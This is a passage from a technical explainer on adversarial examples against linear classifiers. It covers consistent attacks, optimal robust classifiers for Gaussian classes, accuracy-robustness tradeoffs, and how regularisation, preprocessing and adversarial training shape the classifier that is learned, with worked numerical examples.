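The condition is the distance formula with w⊥ in place of w. If θ is the angle between the classifier's weights and the true ones, then ‖w⊥‖₂ = ‖w‖₂ sin θ, so the smallest consistent attack is 1/sin θ times as long as the smallest unrestricted one. A linear classifier whose weights point in exactly the true direction has no consistent attacks in any number of dimensions.

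The two-pixel classifier with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 shows how this test differs from the label test. Because the classifier has a bias, the full score replaces w·x. Suppose the true class is +1 whenever x₂ is above 0.5, so that the true score is x₂ − 0.5. The shortest L2 attack on the image (3, 4) has length 4 and moves it to (0.6, 0.8). The true label is still +1, so the attack is adversarial under the label test. But it is not consistent, because the true score has fallen from 3.5 to 0.3. A consistent attack can change only the first pixel, so it needs a length of 20/3, or about 6.7.

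### How many inputs are open to attack

If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the classifier's score follows a bell curve with standard deviation √(wᵀΣw). The probability that a random input has a consistent L2 attack of size ε is then

2Φ(ε‖w⊥‖₂ / √(wᵀΣw)) − 1,

where Φ(t) is again the share of a standard bell curve below t.

Suppose there are d independent coordinates, each with variance 1/d, so that inputs have a length of about 1. The formula becomes 2Φ(ε√(d(1 − m²))) − 1, where m = cos θ is the correlation between the classifier's weights and the true ones. The following figures for ε = 0.1 are a calculation from this formula, not results from the paper. The clean error is θ/π (with θ in radians), assuming that the true rule assigns labels without noise:

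| Correlation with true weights | Clean error | Inputs with a consistent attack, d = 100 | Inputs with a consistent attack, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 61% | almost 100% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 34% | almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 11% | 84% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An adversary allowed to change the true score could flip the label of 68 percent of inputs at d = 100, whatever the correlation. Forbidding such changes therefore hardly protects the classifier when the correlation is 0.5.

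The rise with dimension also depends on the data, so it is not clear support for the original linear argument. The average distance from an input to the classifier's boundary is 0.8/√d, or 0.08 at d = 100 and 0.008 at d = 10,000. The distance between the class averages shrinks at the same rate, to 0.016 at d = 10,000, as in the earlier case of a thin signal.

The size test is inconclusive here too. At d = 10,000, a perturbation of 0.1 is small compared with an input's length, which is 1, and with the distance between two random inputs, which is about 1.4. But it is six times the distance between the class averages.

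Some of the successful attacks in the table correct an error instead of causing one. With a correlation of 0.5 and d = 100, the attack flips the label of 61 percent of inputs. A further calculation shows that about 36 percent of all inputs change from the right label to the wrong one, and the other 25 percent change from wrong to right.

Vilucchio and colleagues therefore define two error rates. The *consistent boundary error* is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right until a consistent attack changes its prediction, which is 36 percent in this example. The *consistent robust error* also includes inputs that the classifier got wrong before any attack, so it equals the clean error plus the consistent boundary error, or about 70 percent.

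They also prove that for Gaussian data with noise-free labels, the consistent robust error in L2 at size ε equals the ordinary robust error at size ε sin θ. Forbidding changes to the true score therefore has the same effect as lowering the size limit for an unrestricted adversary. The limit falls by 13 percent at a correlation of 0.5 and by 86 percent at 0.99.

### What more data can fix

Training examples help by turning the classifier's weights toward the true ones. Vilucchio and colleagues derive exact limiting error rates as the number of examples n and the dimension d grow with n/d fixed. They shrink the L2 bound ε in proportion to 1/√d, because a fixed bound would eventually let the adversary flip almost every label. Simulations with 500 dimensions agree closely with the theory.

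Both kinds of robust error fall as n/d increases. They are about equal when data are scarce, and then the consistent robust error falls faster. This is because a consistent adversary can use only the part of the classifier's weight vector that is perpendicular to the true weight vector, which shrinks as the two align, while an unrestricted adversary can still use the whole vector.

The remaining misalignment has two sources. One is a poor choice of training method or settings, which a better choice can fix. Vilucchio and colleagues call this the algorithmic gap. The other is the finite training set, which leaves a statistical gap even with the best possible method. If the true weights come from a continuous distribution, the lowest achievable clean error shrinks in proportion to d/n but never reaches zero, and some inputs are always open to consistent attacks.

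Even a very small gap can matter in high dimension. By the formula above, a classifier with a clean error of 0.3 percent at d = 10,000 still has consistent attacks of size 0.1 on 7.5 percent of inputs. If the best clean error keeps falling as d/n, the number of examples n would have to grow as d to the power 1.5 to hold that share constant.

A learner can avoid the statistical gap for some linear rules. When the true weights can take only certain discrete values, or when most of them are zero, it can recover them exactly with enough data.

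In this model, the attacks come from errors in estimating the weights, not from linearity itself. The true rule is also linear, and a linear classifier perfectly aligned with it has no consistent attacks. With the line images, by contrast, no amount of data would make a linear classifier follow the direction of the line.

### Adding more features

In a second model, the classifier can have more inputs than the true rule needs. The label depends linearly on d hidden variables, and the classifier uses p features. When p is larger than d, the first d features are noisy copies of the hidden variables and the rest are pure noise. The adversary changes the hidden variables without changing the true score, and the features change accordingly.

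More training data reduced every error rate in this model, but the best number of features depended on the amount of data. As the ratio of features to training examples grew, the ordinary robust error and the consistent boundary error stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the consistent robust error fell. The consistent robust error is the sum of the clean error and the consistent boundary error, so the clean error must have fallen by more than any rise in the consistent boundary error. The extra features therefore made the classifier right more often, even when they left slightly more of its correct decisions open to attack.

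With extremely many features, both consistent error rates reverse direction, as Vilucchio and colleagues prove for logistic regression with L2 attacks. The classifier's correlation with the true rule approaches zero, so it comes close to guessing. It makes more errors overall, and the boundary error falls because fewer correct decisions are left to flip. A lower boundary error therefore doesn't show that a classifier is better.

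A small neural network trained on the same artificial data showed the same trends as the linear classifier did in the moderate range. In tests of linear classifiers on MNIST zeros and ones and on pictures of sandals and ankle boots, the boundary error again rose with the number of features, while the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of data.

### When nobody knows the true rule

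That last test used real images with artificial labels. Vilucchio and colleagues trained a linear classifier on transformed versions of the images and treated its output as the truth. They needed some such substitute because a consistent attack is undefined without a known true score. The experiment tests whether the theory holds for non-Gaussian data, but it provides little evidence about labels that people would give.

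Requiring an unchanged true score also excludes many attacks that preserve the label, such as the shorter attack on the two-pixel image. The consistent robust error is therefore a lower bound on the error from label-preserving attacks, and the ordinary robust error is an upper bound. These bounds can be far apart when a classifier is well aligned. As a next step, Vilucchio and colleagues suggest allowing small changes in the true score, which would narrow the gap.

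The theory does not model what a person sees. A consistent perturbation can be obvious to the eye, or even add a recognisable shape to the image, as long as the assumed score stays the same. If the assumed score is wrong, as total brightness would be for the lines, a perturbation that any viewer would call adversarial may not count as adversarial under the theory.

No one has written down the score people use to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, so we can't use the score test to decide whether the attack on the logistic regression model was fair. We could at least settle the label test by showing the attacked digits to a panel of people, as Tramèr and colleagues did with theirs.

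## The most robust linear classifier for a known distribution

A linear classifier may be fragile only because its weights are badly chosen. To find the best that linear classifiers can do, suppose that the distribution of each class is known exactly. The lowest possible robust error then depends only on the data and the perturbations available to the adversary, not on training. For two Gaussian classes of the same shape, the lowest robust error of any classifier is known exactly, and a linear classifier achieves it.

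### Moving the classes together

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proves this for two equally common classes with averages μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The adversary can add any perturbation of size up to ε, measured in L2, L-infinity or any other norm, and the attacked input keeps its original label.

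In a simple attack, the adversary picks one vector z of size at most ε, subtracts it from every input in class +1 and adds it to every input in class −1. The class averages move to μ − z and −(μ − z), while the spread around each stays the same, so the classes overlap more.

The overlap depends on the remaining distance relative to the noise. A gap of 1 between two classes is obvious if inputs vary by 0.1 in that direction, and hard to see if they vary by 10. The adversary's best z therefore solves this problem:

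minimise √((μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z)) over all z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε.

Let α be the minimum. If every coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation 1, α is the Euclidean length of μ − z. The theorem is that no classifier has a robust error below Φ(−α), where Φ(t) is again the share of a standard bell curve below t, and that a linear classifier without a bias achieves this error.

In the first half of the proof, the adversary moves the classes together. Even a classifier designed with full knowledge of z then has to separate two Gaussian classes whose means are each α standard deviations from the midpoint, and the lowest possible error on that task is Φ(−α). The adversary may have better attacks, so every classifier's robust error is at least Φ(−α).

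The other half shows that the linear classifier with weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z) does no worse. By the definition of the dual norm, an adversary can lower a score by at most ε‖w‖∗. The scores of class +1 average w·μ and have a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw), so the accuracy under attack is

Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖∗) / √(wᵀΣw)).

For these weights, z is the worst allowed perturbation, so ε‖w‖∗ = w·z. If another allowed perturbation moved the score further, shifting z slightly toward it would bring the averages closer together, and z would not be the minimizer. The numerator is therefore w·(μ − z) = α² and the denominator is α, so the accuracy is Φ(α) and the robust error is Φ(−α), which matches the first half.

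Bhagoji and colleagues derive the first half from a more general theorem that applies to almost any pair of distributions. They call two inputs adversarially indistinguishable if the adversary can turn both into the same input. When the two belong to different classes, every classifier gets at least one of them wrong under attack. Let s be the largest share of each class that can be paired off with indistinguishable inputs from the other class. The lowest robust error of any classifier is then s/2.

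### One strong coordinate and a hundred weak ones

For an L-infinity adversary and independent noise of equal size in every coordinate, the best z moves each coordinate of the average toward zero by ε, stopping if it reaches zero first. This operation is called soft thresholding. The most robust classifier weights each coordinate by what is left of its average, so it ignores every coordinate whose average is within ε of zero.

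The following example is calculated from these formulas and does not come from any of the papers. The inputs have 101 coordinates, each with a noise standard deviation of 1. The first coordinate averages 2 in class +1 and −2 in class −1. Each of the other hundred averages 0.2 in class +1 and −0.2 in class −1. The adversary can change every coordinate by up to 0.5.

The most accurate classifier is the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives one feature a weight of 2 and the other 100 a weight of 0.2 each. The length of μ is √(4 + 100 × 0.04) = 2.83, so the clean accuracy is Φ(2.83), or 99.8 percent. But the absolute weights add up to 22, so the attack shifts the score by 11. The average score in class +1 is 8, with a standard deviation of 2.83, so the accuracy under attack is Φ((8 − 11)/2.83), or 14.4 percent.

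The most robust classifier uses only the first coordinate, because a perturbation of 0.5 is more than enough to cancel the average of each weak coordinate. Its clean accuracy is Φ(2), or 97.7 percent, and its accuracy under attack is Φ(1.5), or 93.3 percent. Giving up two percentage points of clean accuracy gains 79 points under attack. No classifier, linear or not, can exceed 93.3 percent under attack.

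The adversary enforces that limit by moving the weak coordinates by only 0.2, which reduces their averages to zero. Moving them by the full 0.5 would reverse the averages to −0.3, and a classifier designed for that attack could use the reversed signal. The nearest-centroid classifier is not designed for it, so its accuracy is 14.4 percent if the adversary reverses the averages, compared with 85.6 percent if the adversary reduces them to zero.

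Smaller budgets call for a compromise between the two classifiers:

| Budget ε | Most accurate classifier, under attack | Most robust classifier: weak weight relative to strong | Most robust classifier, clean | Most robust classifier, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 0.10 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 98.0% | 0.05 | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| 0.15 | 95.2% | 0.03 | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| 0.2 | 89.8% | 0 | 97.7% | 96.4% |
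| 0.5 | 14.4% | 0 | 97.7% | 93.3% |

The classifier in the last two rows has a deviation angle of 45°, while the nearest-centroid classifier has none. This tilt reduces the boundary's L2 distance from the class averages from 2.83 to 2, but increases its L-infinity distance from 0.36 to 2. Tilting the boundary can therefore make a classifier more robust to L-infinity perturbations but less robust to L2 perturbations.

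### Half-spaces grow the least

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same conclusion for L2 with a different argument, which also covers classes of unequal size. A classifier misclassifies the inputs from class +1 that fall in the region it labels −1. An L2 adversary in effect enlarges that region by ε in every direction, because it can push in any input within ε of it. A robust classifier therefore needs regions that gain few inputs when enlarged.

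The key fact is Gaussian isoperimetry, a theorem from the 1970s about Gaussian distributions that vary equally in all directions. Among all regions that contain a given share of the probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when every region is expanded by the same distance.

For any classifier, we can replace the region it labels −1 with a half-space that contains the same share of class +1 and has its boundary perpendicular to μ. We can then replace the region it labels +1 in the same way, using class −1. The clean errors stay the same, and the robust errors cannot rise.

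The two half-spaces together cover the whole space, so the new classifier makes a prediction everywhere. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, which implies that of all regions containing a given share of class +1, the half-space contains the largest possible share of class −1. If the half-spaces overlap, trimming the overlap leaves a linear classifier and can only reduce the errors.

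Unlike the matching proof, this argument shows that for every classifier, there is a single linear classifier that is at least as good on both clean and robust error. Linear classifiers can therefore achieve all the best tradeoffs between the two errors. Dobriban and colleagues also prove a partial converse in one dimension. If a classifier divides the line into intervals wider than the adversary's reach, and its robust error is close to the lowest possible clean error, then it must be nearly linear.

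The isoperimetric argument requires stricter conditions on the covariance. If the noise varies by direction, the class averages must differ only along directions in which it varies least. Rescaling the noise to have equal variance in every direction also turns the adversary's ball of perturbations into an ellipsoid, and only half-spaces facing the directions of least variance are then sure to grow the least. For L-infinity perturbations, Dobriban and colleagues prove that a linear classifier is optimal among all classifiers only when a single coordinate of μ is nonzero. Otherwise, they show that soft thresholding gives the best linear classifier.

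Bhagoji and colleagues' proof holds for any invertible covariance matrix and any norm, but assumes the classes are equally common. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) extends the L-infinity result to classes of unequal size. The weights stay the same, and the classifier gains a bias equal to half the logarithm of the ratio of the class sizes.

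Much less is certain with three classes. Suppose their averages lie on a line. A natural classifier then cuts the space into two half-spaces with a strip between them. Dobriban and colleagues show that the most robust classifier of this form either ignores the middle class or gives it a strip wider than 2ε, because an adversary can push every input out of a narrower strip. A slight change in the class sizes can switch the best choice from one to the other. They conjecture that no other classifier does better, but have proved this only in special cases.

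One of their results applies to boundary tilting and does not require a Gaussian assumption. If some coordinates are zero for every input, then in any norm, a classifier that treats them as zero is at least as robust as one that responds to them. Tilting the boundary toward a direction in which the data do not vary therefore never improves robustness.

### When the most accurate classifier is also the most robust

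For equally common classes, the most accurate weights are Σ⁻¹μ and the most robust are Σ⁻¹(μ − z), where z is the adversary's best perturbation. The two point in the same direction when subtracting z shrinks every coordinate of μ by the same proportion. This always happens when the adversary is limited in L2 norm and each class has equal variance in every direction, because the shortest way to bring the class means together is to move them straight toward each other.

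More generally, Bhagoji and colleagues show that the same classifier is best for every budget if the adversary's norm measures distance relative to the noise, as α does. In the 101-coordinate example, the nearest-centroid classifier is 99.0 percent accurate against an L2 budget of 0.5, while a classifier that used only the first coordinate would be 93.3 percent accurate.

For an L-infinity adversary, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues give the exact condition. There must be a constant c, at least as large as ε, with two properties:

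- Every coordinate that the most accurate classifier uses has an average of c or −c, with the same sign as its weight.
- Every coordinate that it ignores has an average between −c and c.

If the noise is independent across coordinates, this means all the nonzero averages must be equal in size. They cannot imagine such symmetry in practice, so they expect most natural tasks to involve some trade-off.

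The earlier Gaussian examples, in which every coordinate carries the same signal, have this symmetry. With 100 coordinates that average 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the nearest-centroid classifier had a robust error of 15.9 percent, the lowest any classifier can achieve. With 10,000 coordinates that average 0.02, the same ε is larger than every average, so the adversary can make the two classes identical and no classifier can do better than guessing.

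### Two measures of a small change

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) attributes vulnerability to a mismatch between two measures of distance. One comes from the data and measures a change relative to the usual variation in that direction. The other is the norm that limits the adversary. Where the two disagree, a change that is small in the adversary's norm can shift the classifier's score substantially.

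A feature is useful but non-robust if it helps to predict the class on clean inputs but an adversary can cancel or reverse its connection with the class. Each of the hundred weak coordinates is such a feature at ε = 0.5, so using them can make a classifier more accurate on clean inputs.

The mismatch can also arise in L2. In another calculation of this kind, one coordinate averages 1 in class +1 and −1 in class −1, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The second is the better guide to the class, but its averages are much closer together. The adversary has an L2 budget of 0.2:

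| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | (1, 20) | 98.7% | 67.2% |
| Most robust | (1, 2.1) | 91.8% | 82.5% |
| First coordinate only | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 78.8% |

The most accurate classifier relies mainly on the low-variance coordinate. The most robust one gives that coordinate about a tenth as much relative weight, but still uses it because an L2 adversary who attacks one coordinate has less budget left for the other.

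Ilyas and colleagues prove that robust training has a similar effect in their Gaussian model, where the learner estimates the average and covariance of each class. Against an L2 adversary, the learner finds the true averages but inflates the covariance, so directions of low variance count for less. They also prove that if the total variance is fixed, the model is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in every direction.

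However, they measure vulnerability by how much an adversary can reduce the probability that the model assigns to inputs of a known class, rather than by robust error. Their formula does not contain μ, so it gives the same value whether the classes are far apart or almost coincide. Bhagoji and colleagues' α is more informative about classification because it depends on the distance between the classes as well as on the mismatch.

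### What robustness costs in accuracy

Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that, for equally common classes and a small L-infinity budget ε, the clean accuracy lost by choosing the most robust classifier grows no faster than ε². A small budget turns the best weights by an angle roughly proportional to ε, and accuracy is almost flat near its maximum, so the turn reduces accuracy very little. The loss also quickly approaches zero as the classes move apart. In the 101-coordinate example, it is only 0.1 percentage points at ε = 0.1.

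Unequal class sizes create a trade-off even for an L2 adversary and a round cloud. In this case, the weights stay proportional to μ but the threshold moves. Dobriban and colleagues plot an example where μ has length 1, one fifth of the inputs belong to class +1, and ε is 0.5. Their formulas give these errors:

| Classifier | Threshold for x·μ | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% |
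| Most robust | 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Always predicts the common class | none | 20% | 20% |

The classifier that is most accurate without an attack does worse under attack than one that ignores its input. The attack weakens the evidence that an input provides, so the most robust classifier relies more on the class sizes. As a result, it misclassifies 65 percent of the rare class even without an attack, compared with 38 percent for the most accurate classifier.

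Unequal class sizes normally make classification easier, because guessing the common class is right more often. But Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues prove that a slight imbalance can raise the clean error of the most robust classifier if the perturbation budget ε is large enough. For example, take a single coordinate whose mean is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with unit noise and ε = 0.8. Changing the class split from 50–50 to 40–60 raises the most robust classifier's clean error from 15.9 to 21.5 percent, while the error of the most accurate classifier falls from 15.9 to 15.4 percent.

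A more general trade-off applies to every classifier and every distribution. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, proves that the clean error and the robust error add up to at least the share of inputs within ε of the decision boundary. This is because if an adversary can flip the prediction for an input, either the original prediction or the flipped one is wrong.

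In the 101-coordinate example, 85.6 percent of inputs lie within 0.5 of the nearest-centroid boundary in L-infinity, so the two errors must add up to at least 85.6 percent. For the classifier that uses only the first coordinate, 6.1 percent of inputs lie that close to the boundary. If every nearly optimal classifier has many inputs close to its boundary, a robust classifier must give up some accuracy.

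Some tasks do not meet this condition. Ilyas and colleagues describe distributions for which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although standard training would choose another that is equally accurate but fragile.

### Vulnerability that belongs to the task

For two Gaussian classes with equal covariance, a linear classifier achieves the lowest possible robust error, so a deep network with unlimited data could not improve on it. Fawzi and colleagues attribute vulnerability to low flexibility, but that cannot explain it in this case.

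In the 101-coordinate example, the nearest-centroid classifier misclassifies 85.6 percent of inputs under attack. 6.7 points of this are unavoidable, since every classifier has at least that much robust error on this task. The other 79 points come from choosing the weights for clean accuracy alone, not from the restriction to linear classifiers.

In Nakkiran's 2019 construction, by contrast, each coordinate is 1 or −1 and matches the true class only 51 percent of the time. Rounding each coordinate to 1 or −1 before adding them up defeats an adversary who can change each one by 0.5.

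Any linear classifier does much worse than rounding, which gets only 2.3 percent of inputs wrong with 10,000 coordinates. Suppose the classifier has no bias, and let W be the sum of its absolute weights. Its score, counted as positive when the prediction is right, averages at most 0.02W on clean inputs. The attack subtracts 0.5W from every score, which lowers the average to −0.48W or below. No score can fall below −1.5W after the attack, so at least 32 percent of inputs must be misclassified.

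Yet these data have nearly the same averages and variances as a Gaussian problem in which no classifier is robust. Each coordinate averages 0.02 times the class label, with a standard deviation of almost exactly 1. If the coordinates were Gaussian, an adversary could make the classes identical by moving each coordinate by 0.02.

In Nakkiran's data, each coordinate takes one of two values that are 2 apart, so any two different inputs differ by 2 in at least one coordinate. An adversary who can move each input by 0.5 therefore cannot make two different inputs identical. Bhagoji and colleagues' pairing theorem then implies that the attack does not raise the lowest possible error.

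Gaussian classes with equal covariance are shifted copies of each other. When two classes of any shape are shifted copies, an adversary can make them identical by moving each one halfway toward the other, so the distance between their averages limits the robustness of every classifier. Nakkiran's two classes contain the same inputs in different proportions, so shifting one does not turn it into the other. Similarly, no shift turns the images of vertical lines into images of horizontal ones. In both of these cases, the distance between the averages limits linear classifiers but not more flexible ones.

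Nakkiran's example also depends on the wide gap between the two values. Modest noise can make the rounding classifier lose its robustness. Suppose we add Gaussian noise to each of the 10,000 coordinates before the attack. By a rough calculation, the classifier's accuracy under attack falls from 97.7 percent to about 91 percent if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and to about 37 percent at 0.25. Its clean accuracy hardly changes.

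Real images may not resemble either model. Bahmani warns against generalising from theories in which a simple predictor is nearly optimal, as it is for Gaussian classes. Bhagoji and colleagues' pairing theorem avoids this problem because it applies directly to a set of images. They used it on 2,000 threes and 2,000 sevens from MNIST, counting two images as indistinguishable if they were at most 2ε apart.

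For L-infinity budgets up to 0.4, the lowest robust error that any classifier could achieve on these images was almost always zero. At 0.5, the adversary can turn every pixel mid-grey, so no classifier can beat guessing. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy caused 99 percent error on threes and sevens with a budget of 0.25, and this evidence suggests that almost none of that error was inherent to the task.

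The estimate is optimistic, because a larger sample would contain more pairs of similar images, and a classifier that separates 4,000 known images may fail on new ones. It also places no limit on what a better linear classifier could achieve. Flexible networks do not reach the lowest possible error either. The networks that Bhagoji and colleagues trained to resist L2 attacks had errors above the minimum for the same images, and the gap widened as the attack budget grew.

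## How training and data decide which linear classifier is learned

Training may not produce a robust linear classifier even when one exists for the task. Many flat boundaries may separate the same training inputs, and the one that training produces depends on the penalty for large weights, the scaling of the inputs, the optimiser and the number of examples.

### Weaker regularisation, steeper tilt

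In Tanay and Griffin's half-noise problem with 5 percent random images, the SVM's deviation angle was 3° with regularisation and 87° without it. A flat boundary in 10,000 dimensions can give any labels to 10,000 linearly independent images, so the SVM without regularisation could fit the random images too. It found a direction that separated them in the training set but did not separate new random images. Without regularisation, an SVM maximises the smallest distance from the boundary to any training image, which here made the average distance very small.

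Tanay and Griffin then trained linear SVMs on 3s and 7s from MNIST at seven levels of regularisation, each ten times weaker than the last. The deviation angle rose almost steadily, from 4° at the strongest level to 83° at the weakest. Test error was lowest at the fourth level and rose over the three weaker levels, while training error approached zero.

The average signed distance to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of the deviation angle. At 4° it is close to the maximum that the class averages allow, and at 83° it is an eighth of that maximum. If the angle rose in equal steps, the most accurate classifier had a deviation angle of about 45° and an average distance of about 70 percent of the maximum. The best accuracy on this task therefore required some deviation, but much less than 83°.

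At the strongest regularisation level, the weights looked like the average 3 minus the average 7. As regularisation weakened, they picked up other smooth patterns, and at the weakest levels they looked like random noise. To see where the tilt came from, Tanay and Griffin sorted the directions perpendicular to the nearest-centroid weights by how much the training images varied along them. The moderately regularised classifiers tilted mainly toward high-variance directions, and the overfitted ones relied more on low-variance directions. None tilted toward directions with zero variance, because a direction can help fit the training labels only if the images vary along it. The most accurate classifier used each direction roughly in proportion to the variation along it.

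### Why a penalty on the weights limits the tilt

Dividing all the weights and the bias by ten does not move the boundary, so it isn't obvious why penalising large weights should change the boundary's direction. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* explains this through the training loss. An SVM minimises the hinge loss, max(1 − s, 0), where s is the score, counted as positive when the label is right. The score is the length of the weight vector times the signed distance d to the boundary, so the loss is

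max(1 − ‖w‖₂d, 0).

An input on the correct side adds nothing to the loss once it is farther than 1/‖w‖₂ from the boundary. This distance is 0.1 if the weight vector has length 10, and 100 if it has length 0.01.

When the weight vector is very long, almost all of the loss comes from misclassified inputs. Training then minimises the average distance by which inputs lie on the wrong side of the boundary, and the boundary can pass very close to correctly classified inputs while barely increasing the loss. When the weight vector is very short, every input contributes to the loss, and the average loss is 1 minus the product of ‖w‖₂ and the average signed distance from the boundary. Training then maximises that average distance, which is greatest at a deviation angle of zero if the classes are of equal size. The L2 penalty controls the length of w and so determines where training falls between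 these extremes. The same argument applies to logistic regression.

We calculated both extremes for the four two-pixel images from earlier. With almost no penalty, the SVM has weights proportional to (0, 1) and a deviation angle of 31°. Adding a penalty of 5‖w‖₂² to the average hinge loss changes the weights to (0.075, 0.125), which point exactly in the nearest-centroid direction. But the loss is then the same for every bias from −1 to 0.275, even though a bias of −0.1 labels all four images correctly and a bias of 0.2 labels all of them +1.

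The same problem appears on real digits. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* reports results for SVMs trained on every pair of MNIST digits, with 81 penalty strengths per pair. For 1s against 8s, the strongest penalty gave very high training and test errors, because the average signed distance does not depend on the bias. Training error was lowest with weak penalties, the average distance was greatest with strong ones, and test error was lowest in between. A comparison of 7s against 9s and 0s against 1s showed that how far the boundary tilted under weak penalties depended on how hard the digits were to separate.

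### Adversarial training in closed form

For most models, adversarial training has to search for the worst perturbation of each training input. For a linear classifier, there is a formula.

Take any loss g that falls as the score for the correct class rises. A perturbation of size ε can lower that score by at most ε‖w‖∗, so the worst-case loss on an input x of class y is

g(y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖∗).

The two-pixel classifier with weights (3, 4) and bias −5 gives the image (1, 1) a score of 2. If ε is 0.2, an L2 adversary can reduce the score to 1 and an L-infinity adversary can reduce it to 0.6. The hinge loss stays at zero under the L2 attack but rises to 0.4 under the L-infinity attack.

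Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noticed that in the L-infinity case, where the dual norm is the L1 norm, adversarial training resembles adding an L1 penalty on the weights. The difference is that adversarial training puts the norm inside the loss. An ordinary penalty adds to the training objective however well the classifier does, but in adversarial training with the hinge loss, an input stops contributing once its score exceeds 1 + ε‖w‖∗.

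Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, found the conditions under which a penalty and an adversary are exactly equivalent. Their adversary has one budget c for the whole training set and can divide it among the inputs in any way. If no flat boundary separates the training data, the worst total hinge loss is

c‖w‖∗ + the total hinge loss on the original inputs.

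The proof has two steps. First, moving an input by a distance t raises its hinge loss by at most t‖w‖∗, so the whole budget c can add at most c‖w‖∗. Second, if the data are not separable, every linear classifier misclassifies at least one input, and the adversary can reach this bound by using the whole budget on that input, where the loss can rise at the full rate of ‖w‖∗ per unit of distance.

For L2 perturbations, the penalty is the length of the weight vector. The standard SVM squares this length, but Xu and colleagues note that the two versions are equivalent once the strength of the penalty is adjusted. An SVM with an L2 penalty therefore already trains against an adversary. This adversary differs from the one in standard adversarial training, which has a separate budget ε for every input.

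With n inputs, that stronger adversary can add up to nε‖w‖∗ to the loss. It adds the full amount when every score is below 1, so adversarial training and a norm penalty are then the same. It adds less when many inputs have higher scores. Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too pessimistic for ordinary noise, which is unlikely to push every input in its worst direction at once, but an adversary who attacks inputs at test time can do this.

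They also extended the equivalence to SVMs with curved boundaries, where the perturbations apply to features computed from the input. *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"* (Forghani and Sadoghi, 2013) gives a counterexample to a theorem that linked robustness in those features directly to robustness in the original inputs. The linear result does not depend on that theorem.

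### Rescaling the pixels undoes the protection

An L2 penalty limits tilt only if the classifier works on raw pixels. Tanay and Griffin repeated the experiment with 3s and 7s after each of two common preprocessing steps, choosing the regularisation that gave the best accuracy in each case. Pixel normalisation rescales every pixel to the same variance. PCA whitening first rotates the data onto axes along which they vary independently, then rescales each axis to the same variance.

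| Preprocessing | Test error | Deviation angle, as a share of a right angle | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel normalisation | 1.2% | 0.95 | Changes pixels away from the digit, near the edge of the image |
| PCA whitening | 1.5% | 1.00 | Invisible, with a length of about 10⁻¹⁸ |

Both classifiers were slightly more accurate than the best one without preprocessing. With whitening, numerical errors had left a little variance in directions that should have had none, and rescaling magnified it enormously. The resulting classifier was sensitive even to random noise, but it did very well on the original test digits. Tanay and Griffin note that setting a minimum variance for rescaling would avoid this extreme case.

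Xu and colleagues' equivalence explains the failure. Suppose pixel i has standard deviation σᵢ, and we divide its value by σᵢ before training. If its weight relative to the original pixel is wᵢ, its weight after rescaling is σᵢwᵢ, so the squared penalty becomes

σ₁²w₁² + σ₂²w₂² + …

A weight on a pixel with standard deviation 0.001 then adds 90,000 times less to the penalty than an equal weight on a pixel with standard deviation 0.3. The penalty still protects against perturbations that are small compared with each pixel's usual variation, but the adversary's limit applies to the original pixels.

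Xu and colleagues mention that the same kind of rescaling often helps classifiers do well on new data. The two findings are compatible because new digits differ from old ones mostly in pixels that vary a lot. Protecting each pixel in proportion to its variation therefore works well for new digits, but it gives little protection to the pixels that hardly ever vary, which an adversary is free to change.

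### Matching the penalty to the attack

The closed form shows that the penalty should use the dual norm of the weights, which is the L1 norm for an L-infinity attack. Vilucchio and colleagues recommend the same penalty against consistent attacks. A learner usually can't control how well its weights align with the true ones, but it can penalise the dual norm, which limits how far a consistent attack can move the score.

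The 101-coordinate example from the previous section shows how much this can matter. The first coordinate averages 2 in class +1, the other hundred average 0.2, and the noise has standard deviation 1. Suppose a learner knows these averages, μ, and chooses weights to maximise the average score of class +1 minus half the variance of the scores:

w·μ − ½‖w‖₂².

The solution is w = μ, the most accurate classifier. Adding an L2 penalty shortens the weight vector without changing its direction, so accuracy under an L-infinity attack of size 0.5 stays at 14.4 percent. Subtracting ε‖w‖₁ instead, as adversarial training does, gives the soft-thresholded weights, which are the most robust. With ε = 0.5, this raises accuracy under the same attack to 93.3 percent. This calculation is not from any of the papers.

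A penalty with the matching norm also needs the right strength. At ε = 0.1, the matched penalty halves the weak weights instead of removing them. Halving them is the best choice against an attack of size 0.1 but a poor one against an attack of size 0.5.

### When many classifiers fit the data perfectly

If a flat boundary can separate the training data, ordinary training can make the loss arbitrarily small by lengthening the weight vector. The same holds for adversarial training if some separating boundary is more than ε from every training input. In both cases, many directions of the weight vector allow an arbitrarily small loss, and the optimiser determines which one training approaches.

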